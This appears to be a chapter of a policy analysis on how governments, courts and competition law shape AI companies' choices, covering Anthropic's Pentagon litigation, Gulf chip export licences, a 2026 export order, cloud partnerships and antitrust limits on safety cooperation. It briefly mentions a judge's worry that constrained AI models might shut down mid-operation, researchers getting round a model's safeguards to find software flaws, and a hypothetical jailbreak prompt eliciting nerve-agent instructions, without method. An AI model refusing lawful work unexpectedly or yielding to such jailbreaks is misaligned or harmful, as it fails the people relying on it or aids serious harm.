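On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court (a rehearing en banc). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at important points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

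The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

Contractors have had to act in the meantime. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

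### Refusing, buying elsewhere and barring others

The dispute involves three powers, which the courts treated differently, although people often discuss it publicly as a single contest over who controls military AI.

A company can still refuse a Pentagon contract, but it may now lose the business of the Pentagon's other suppliers as well. Neither court ordered Anthropic to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The administration had threatened to force a sale under the Defense Production Act but had apparently dropped that threat by 27 February, as an early analysis in Lawfare noted, so no judge had to decide whether the Act could compel one. Lin held that being stubborn about contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted the refusal as a lawful reason for excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law.

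Nobody seriously disputed that the government could buy AI from another company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her injunctions left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit held that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it saw as a security risk. Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon's systems to another supplier. If Hegseth had simply accepted that offer, there might have been little to sue over.

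The power to bar others from using Claude was the real subject of the litigation, and the government claimed it in three widths.

- The narrowest bar covers the Pentagon's own supply chain. It stops contractors from using Claude in work for the Pentagon. Lin struck it down under section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it under section 4713, so it remains in force.
- Trump's ban covered every federal agency, including many with no role in defence. Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out. The D.C. Circuit's case did not concern it.
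- Hegseth's order to contractors went furthest, since it would have stopped them from dealing with Anthropic even in unrelated civilian business. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this, and Lin struck it down.

A shipbuilder may therefore use Claude to plan civilian work but not to perform a Navy contract. In practice, separating the two may be so much trouble that the shipbuilder stops using Claude altogether. The narrow ban would then have part of the effect intended for the widest one.

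### Whether a contractor's limits amount to a veto

Anthropic's argument starts from any supplier's freedom to decline work it believes is wrong, as when a printer turns down a pamphlet or an engineer refuses to certify a bridge. The case is stronger when the supplier knows of a defect that the buyer may not see. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Retired senior officers, former judges and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the company.

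The government argues that voters choose a president to direct the armed forces but have no such control over Amodei. If each supplier could decide which lawful missions its products may serve, military policy would depend on the consciences of a few executives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that balancing the risks is up to the president and the secretary. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) also quotes Katsas on a practical danger, that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause an operation to fail.

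Thayer (2026) made the most careful case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor that becomes essential to military missions and then reserves control over lawful uses.

The two sides' principles conflict less than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei has said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If both sides know about a limit before the sale, the government can accept it or find another supplier. Control during an operation is different, because a commander who depends on Claude mid-mission can't find a replacement in time.

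The two contract terms belong to the first kind, and Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" fits them poorly, since by his own account the Pentagon had many other vendors. The claim fits two other episodes better. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. In an emergency, this would give a company executive a part in the decision. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a hint that Anthropic might interfere, although Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

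These are reasonable grounds for a customer to worry about a supplier. They could justify more testing, a different vendor, or a contract without real-time permissions. They are weaker grounds for a national security designation, especially when the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it.

Congress, which is also elected, attached conditions to the secretary's power to exclude suppliers, a point Hegseth's supporters tend to overlook when they appeal to elected government. A court that enforces those conditions against him is upholding one elected body's decision against another's, not letting a contractor set military policy.

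### Rivals' terms and the effect of the refusal

Hegseth's January order required any rival that signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon to accept the "any lawful use" clause. He told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" as part of their deal. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. He was criticizing a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his claims need independent support. Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's terms, so it does not show whether the layer can block a lawful task that the Pentagon wants done. If it can, OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had, because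 Anthropic's restrictions on those two uses were only promises in a contract. If it can't, the layer may still reduce errors, but OpenAI has not secured the limits that Anthropic lost business over.

There is little sign that the refusal reduced what the military could do. Anthropic could not stop a forbidden use, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The ruling in August records no plan to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so the refusal may not have prevented any imminent use. The military meanwhile confirmed it was using AI in the war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The refusal did cause delay and expense, because the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. If Claude was the best model for some tasks, the military also got worse results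 on those tasks after removing it.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures following its refusal would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons.

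Anthropic kept its two red lines anyway, which is strong evidence of commitment. But it had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and it did not face the full consequences of its refusal. Lin's injunction took effect within a month and blocked the widest measures, so a public court helped Anthropic keep its self-imposed limits. The government also kept dealing with the company. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

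Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but OpenAI had already announced its deal with the Pentagon.

### Privacy protection by statute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but it also argued that people's privacy should depend on statutes rather than on companies' willingness to protect it. These positions are consistent because a company can deserve protection from retaliation even if its terms of service are a poor way to protect the public's rights.

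Amodei's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. If AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, then "all lawful uses" includes whatever the law has failed to forbid. An agency might lawfully hold people's travel records, purchases and public posts in separate databases. Combining them into a profile of every resident would once have required a huge number of analysts, but a capable model could do much of the work cheaply. Anthropic's contract term was an obstacle to this only while the company insisted on it and the agency used Claude. Americans whose data was at stake could not enforce the term, and a new chief executive could have dropped it.

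A statute would bind the agency whichever model it bought. It could also give a court or inspector the authority to examine the agency's conduct, an authority Anthropic never had. But Congress is slow, and secret surveillance can be hard to detect even when it is illegal. Until a law exists, a company's refusal may be the only obstacle, and legislators can at least learn of a gap in the law from a public refusal.

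A law against AI-driven mass surveillance would settle half of the original dispute. The Pentagon could keep its "all lawful uses" clause, and Anthropic would not need its own exception, because the surveillance it had refused to allow would be illegal. The dispute over autonomous weapons would be harder to settle by law, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude is not yet reliable enough. A statute could require proof of reliability before any such weapon is used, but someone would still have to decide what counts as proof.

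## Foreign partners and export licensing

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to turn down the Pentagon, but a US company that signs with a partner to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi may still need a government licence to ship the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. It can refuse one, attach security conditions, or waive the requirement for recipients it trusts.

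### Microsoft's deal with G42

G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that the Emirati state effectively controls. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies chose each other and agreed on the price, though Microsoft says the US and UAE governments encouraged the partnership. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its investment in G42.

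The two companies also wrote many of the safeguards. US officials worried about G42's past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, and the companies responded with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between Microsoft and G42, as Chavez explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025). Both governments had a say in the text, and Microsoft consulted members of both parties in Congress. G42 promised to follow US export law, raise its security standards and screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. The agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies, though the agreement required neither.

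The US government decided whether any advanced chips could go to the UAE. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft obtained licences to build up computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved much newer chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Almost three-quarters of the licensed computing power therefore depended on a decision that officials made 17 months after the companies announced their deal.

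The licences also affected how the partners work together. Microsoft runs its cloud and AI software in a separate enclave inside G42's data centres, under limits on who can use the chips and for what.

| Decision | Who made it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and price | Microsoft and G42 | Each company's board and owners |
| Safeguards in the contract | Microsoft and G42, after consulting both governments | A joint committee of the two companies |
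| Chip shipments and the conditions on them | The Commerce Department | The Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Running the cloud software | Microsoft, within the licence conditions | Microsoft and the Bureau |

Outsiders have little basis for judging the contract because the companies have not published it, and the committee meant to review compliance every quarter consists of the parties themselves. According to Chavez, the contract appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft operates, so G42 could run a project on another supplier's technology without the contract's safeguards.

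### The Gulf deals at the end of 2026

Other US companies made Gulf deals without a comparable agreement. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned AI campus that G42 owns and pays for. OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms are expected to run the AI systems inside it. Chavez found no contract like Microsoft's for that project or for two large Saudi projects with Humain, a state-owned AI company. In those projects, safeguards had to come mainly from the conditions on chip licences.

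In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor compliance, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025).

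The Bureau then loosened the system on 10 July 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, unless the recipient is the Emirati government or an approved company. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and US firms such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved companies.

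Microsoft chose the Emirati company G42 as a partner in 2024, and the US government now wants G42 to become a US company. G42 and Core42 have only a temporary exemption, and they must apply again to keep it if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027.

By early December 2026, G42's data centre company had finished two buildings at the UAE–US campus and was preparing to bring their 200 megawatts of computing capacity online, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The first phase of Stargate is supposed to reach one gigawatt. Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to Warner's (2026) *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*.

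### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

A company can also refuse foreign customers that the law allows it to serve. Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to serve China's military or to train competing models.

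US chip controls contain a similar ownership test. The Bureau requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. For example, no US exporter can lawfully supply these chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. After Anthropic's decision, the same subsidiary could no longer buy Claude, but it could try another AI developer.

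Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, quickly advertised a plan to move Claude's customers to its own models, with free usage and a cheaper coding service. OpenAI and Google also kept their main AI services out of mainland China, but neither announced a matching ownership rule at the time, so Chinese subsidiaries abroad had American alternatives too. It is hard to tell how many customers went to each. Anthropic's choice probably did more to stop these customers from using Claude than to stop them from using advanced AI.

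An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so the loss was significant but affordable.

Anthropic is also the only body that checks compliance with its rule, and customers can hide who they are. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used those exchanges to improve their own models. Anthropic found the accounts only after very heavy use. Smugglers evade chip controls too, but they risk prosecution, while someone who lies to Anthropic about ownership mainly risks losing an account.

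### The responsibility to examine partners

Export controls and Anthropic's rule both depend on who the customer is and whether it threatens national security. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, concern how a partnership might affect people. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. The companies' responsibility is not a legal obligation in itself, although national laws can turn parts of it into one.

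Under the principles, a company can cause harm itself, contribute to harm by others, or be directly linked to harm through a business relationship. A cloud firm that spies on its own users causes harm. If it customises a tool to help a police force track protesters, it contributes to harm. If the police misuse an ordinary storage service without the firm's help, the firm is only linked to the harm, but it should still try to prevent or reduce it.

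Companies are supposed to find out about such harm through human rights due diligence. A company first looks for people its activities and partnerships could hurt, and should consult them where possible. It then acts on what it finds, tracks whether its actions worked, and reports on them. This continues as long as the relationship lasts, because a customer can change how it uses a product. A company should use any influence it has over a harmful partner, and should consider ending the relationship if it has too little influence and can't gain more.

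Due diligence covers risks that a chip licence can miss. The operator of a data centre in Abu Dhabi could keep every chip away from China and still help the authorities monitor people in the UAE. Microsoft says its agreement with G42 also covers data protection and responsible AI, but people under surveillance cannot read the contract or complain to its compliance committee.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

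Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, shows how hard it can be to track what a customer does. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees protested. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The journalists found what the review had missed, drawing on leaked documents and sources inside the unit and at Microsoft.

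Microsoft ordered a second review with an outside law firm. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, contracts and messages, and did not open the unit's files because Microsoft promises customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

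Microsoft ended only its part in this programme and kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore probably did not end the surveillance, and it gave no remedy to the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

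Due diligence partly succeeded here. Microsoft investigated a powerful customer, admitted that its earlier assurance had been incomplete, and gave up business. But people outside the company noticed the harm, which was the most important step. There had also been warning signs. The Guardian reported that the unit's commander talked to Microsoft's chief executive in 2021 about moving large amounts of intelligence material to Azure, and that Microsoft engineers helped to secure the area where the unit kept it. Microsoft denied knowing what the material was. If that is true, it agreed to store an intelligence agency's secrets without learning enough about them to judge the risk.

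Cloud companies can check for misuse without reading all their customers' files, which would itself be a surveillance problem. They can ask more questions before signing a contract, watch for unusual growth in storage, and include terms that let an independent inspector investigate credible complaints. An intelligence agency may refuse such terms, and a competitor may offer easier ones. A law requiring the same checks of every cloud supplier would make them harder for the agency to avoid.

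### Whether the government should be a gatekeeper

In its December 2025 *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program*, the Center for Data Innovation argues that companies should be able to make foreign deals with little government interference. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours the technology industry. The programme promotes the sale of American AI abroad, and the center wants it to expand exports without every partnership having to go through it. The center argues that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI already win foreign business through ordinary commercial channels, so involving the government would only slow those deals down. It says officials should help where companies struggle to enter a market, for example because financing is scarce.

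This is a sensible argument about export promotion, but it doesn't show that chip licences are unnecessary. The government can stay out of a sales negotiation and still refuse to let sensitive hardware reach a hostile army. The center itself accepts that the government may set terms for foreign partners when the terms protect market access, since it would admit countries to the programme only if they don't shut out American technology firms.

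The security argument for licensing is that the seller doesn't suffer all the harm from a bad sale. If chips from an Abu Dhabi data centre end up helping the Chinese military, the manufacturer has still been paid. A company also has limited power to investigate in a foreign country, while the US government can make inspection a condition of supply. Chavez expected the Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs of how the chips are used, and give US officials inspection rights. The Bureau also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

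The G42 deal is reasonably good evidence that the US government's leverage through export licensing works. Microsoft says it got its first licences largely because of the work it did to meet their security conditions, and G42 cut its ties with Huawei when it needed American approval. G42 might have cut those ties anyway to please Microsoft, but Microsoft had to satisfy the same officials.

Licensing can also serve aims that have little to do with security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Those investments may help the US economy, but they don't make chips in Abu Dhabi more secure. Under the rule, the bureau also promises to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an Emirati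 state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks.

The public had no formal chance to object beforehand, because the export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment period. A better licensing system would publish its criteria and let Congress or an inspector examine favours to particular companies. Abolishing licences would end the inspections along with the favouritism.

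### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government had already decided who in the Gulf could receive chips. On 12 June 2026 it went further and tried to decide who could use an AI model over the internet. Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered customers abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

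The order followed a report that researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and could use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

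Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it responded to the export order by switching both models off for everyone, including users in the United States. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

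The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They usually tell a chip exporter that it needs a licence to deal with particular buyers, mostly in China. A letter that covered every foreigner was unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

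The legal basis was also doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked this power. One of the laws Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Denmark. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which left the wider question of its authority unsettled.

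European governments' own relationship with Anthropic did little to secure their access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access, and EU officials negotiated with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In *Dependence Day?* (2026), France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

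Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* connects the decision to the EU's renewed calls for digital sovereignty, meaning more control over the AI systems and infrastructure Europe depends on. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told a panel that other countries would probably turn somewhat more to Chinese open-weight models. Washington can't switch those off once someone has downloaded them. The order may therefore have weakened the policy behind the Gulf deals, which was to keep other countries on American technology.

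The order also showed that the Gulf states' chip purchases did not guarantee access to the models that run on them. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and a customer there can lose access to a model even when the hardware is licensed and local. When Axios asked a UAE official, Omran Sharaf, what the order meant for his country's plans, he said it was too early to tell.

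Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set by statute, transparent and based on technical facts. In this case a single private letter was enough, and foreign customers lost access without a hearing. The Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic had cut off nine months earlier had no hearing either, and had even less chance of challenging the decision in court.

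European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement between governments could offer more protection if it limited when Washington may cut off access and gave the other side a way to enforce those limits.

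## Alliances between AI companies and competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is the main public limit on alliances between AI companies. It forbids mergers and agreements that harm competition, and it can apply where no export licence is needed, as when Amazon rented computing power to Anthropic. In frontier AI, it applies when cloud companies buy stakes in the developers that rent their computers, and when competing developers cooperate on safety.

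### How cloud companies bind AI developers

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The findings appeared a year later in the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which has many passages blacked out to protect trade secrets. The sums below come from press reports and company announcements up to that date.

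| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the developer | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud spending the developer promised | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this arrangement circular spending. Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for a stake in Halden, the invented developer from the earlier example, and Halden promises to spend $800 million on that company's cloud. Most of the cash returns to the investor as sales, and the investor keeps the stake. The investor's main cost is the machines, which it can rent to someone else if Halden fails. One cloud company made the same point in an internal document, and another listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Halden gets scarce chips,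 probably at a discount, but it can't spend the $800 million with a cheaper supplier.

The investors' shares gave them less control than the size of their investments might suggest. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Contract terms restricted the developers more than the shares did. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. At least one cloud partner was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. Such a term could make it harder for a developer to launch cautiously by first trying a model on a few customers it can watch closely.

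The cloud companies also build competing models, and the partnerships gave them unusually detailed knowledge of a competitor. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Engineers from one company could work inside the other, which a respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation."

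FTC staff listed three things to watch: whether cloud companies would favour their partners when chips or engineers were scarce, whether developers could afford to switch suppliers, and how the cloud companies would use information gained through the partnerships. They took no view on whether anyone had broken the law, which would have required evidence from competitors and customers too. In the FTC's press release, its chair, Lina Khan, warned that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Three days before becoming chair himself, Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth.

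### What the authorities did and how the deals changed

The FTC could compel answers, a power that most outside reviewers of AI companies lack. But its study ended in a report and led to no penalty or order against the companies.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined all three partnerships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but found that Microsoft had not gained control. Merger law concerns changes in who controls a business. A developer can remain independent in this sense but still be unable to move its spending or choose its own release dates.

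The companies have since loosened some of these ties themselves. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The partnerships are less exclusive than when the FTC studied them, but the same three cloud companies now have larger and overlapping interests in the two developers. OpenAI could renegotiate because every cloud company wanted its business, but a small developer would struggle to do the same.

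Outsiders may soon learn more about Anthropic's side. The company listed its shares in November 2026, according to a caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). US securities law requires listed companies to disclose their most important contracts, though they can black out some terms.

### Why rivals might cooperate on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made an early case for alliances between AI companies for responsible development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that markets, liability law and regulation normally push companies to make products safe, but that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how risky a model is, so they can't pay less for a dangerous one, and some of the people at risk are not customers. Testing also takes time, which may lose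 a company the advantage of being first.

The result is a collective action problem. The invented numbers below show what Halden and a competitor, Tarn, would each gain from testing a model fully or rushing it out. Halden's gain is listed first.

| | Tarn tests fully | Tarn rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Halden tests fully | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Halden rushes | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Halden gains more by rushing, whatever Tarn does. If Tarn tests, Halden gets 10 by rushing instead of 8 by testing, and if Tarn rushes, Halden gets 4 instead of 2. Tarn faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 4, although each would get 8 if both tested.

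Askell and her co-authors name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to numbers in the table: gaining a lot if everyone is careful (the 8), losing little if others cheat (the 2), gaining little by cheating (the 10) and losing a lot if everyone cheats (the 4). The fifth is trust. Suppose a new liability law cuts the gain from cheating from 10 to 7. Halden now does best by doing whatever it expects Tarn to do. If *p* is the probability that Tarn tests, testing brings Halden 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and rushing brings 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Testing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If Halden would also lose less by being the only careful one, so that the 2 becomes a 3, the threshold falls to one-half.

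A legislature can change these numbers without the companies meeting. Companies can also change some of them. The paper suggests four ways to improve the odds: correcting false beliefs about AI development, sharing research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding firms that keep to high standards.

The argument depends on the first company having at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have one, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true.

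### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's two main practical activities as a fund for independent safety research and an agreement, announced in March 2025, under which members voluntarily share safety information. The Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one member has led another to fix something.

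Some AI companies also cooperate outside the Forum. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This was more open than the Forum's exchanges, but the tests covered only models that were already public, so a warning could no longer affect the decision to release them.

These efforts build trust and save members from repeating each other's work. They do less to reduce the gain from cheating, because a developer that has shared every flaw it knows of can still profit by releasing its next model early.

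### The same meeting can protect or harm

Companies that fix prices face the same problem as Halden and Tarn. If "tests fully" in the table becomes "keeps its price high" and "rushes" becomes "cuts its price", each company does better by undercutting the other, but when both do so, they earn less than if both had kept prices high. Customers rely on that temptation to keep prices down. Regular contact, shared data and a way to spot cheats help a cartel survive for the same reasons they help rivals keep a safety promise.

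The public has fewer accidents if two AI developers agree to test fully, but customers pay more if the agreement is to keep prices high. Competition law therefore has to look at what the companies agreed to restrict and who gains from the restriction.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall into this category. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason and ask whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits.

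### Four agreements between Halden and Tarn

**Sharing a vulnerability.** Halden discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent, and it warns Tarn, whose model has the same weakness. A court would very probably uphold the warning under the rule of reason, because both companies remain free to compete. In 2015 Congress exempted exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, but the exemption might not cover the nerve agent prompt, which endangers people rather than computer systems. Halden would create an antitrust problem if it also told Tarn that the fix will delay its next model until June, because Tarn would then know it had less need to hurry its own.

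Two AI companies might agree on a standard for testing whether a model can help a novice attack a power station. Under a 1993 law, which Congress later extended to standards bodies, courts must judge such work by the rule of reason. Groups that notify the government can also limit their antitrust liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The standard could still hurt competition if it required a $20 million test that only the largest developers could afford. An open drafting process would give smaller developers a chance to object.

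**Agreeing to delay a release.** Halden and Tarn promise each other that if either company's model fails the test, both will hold back similar models. This may be the most valuable agreement for safety, and it is the hardest to defend in court because it restricts output. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- If Halden pauses by itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, even if public pressure then persuades Tarn to pause too.
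- A contract to pause together carries a considerable risk that a court will find it illegal *per se*.
- Each company could instead sign separately with the same auditor and promise to pause when the auditor reports a failure at either one. One company's failure would still stop the other's work, but an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
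- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

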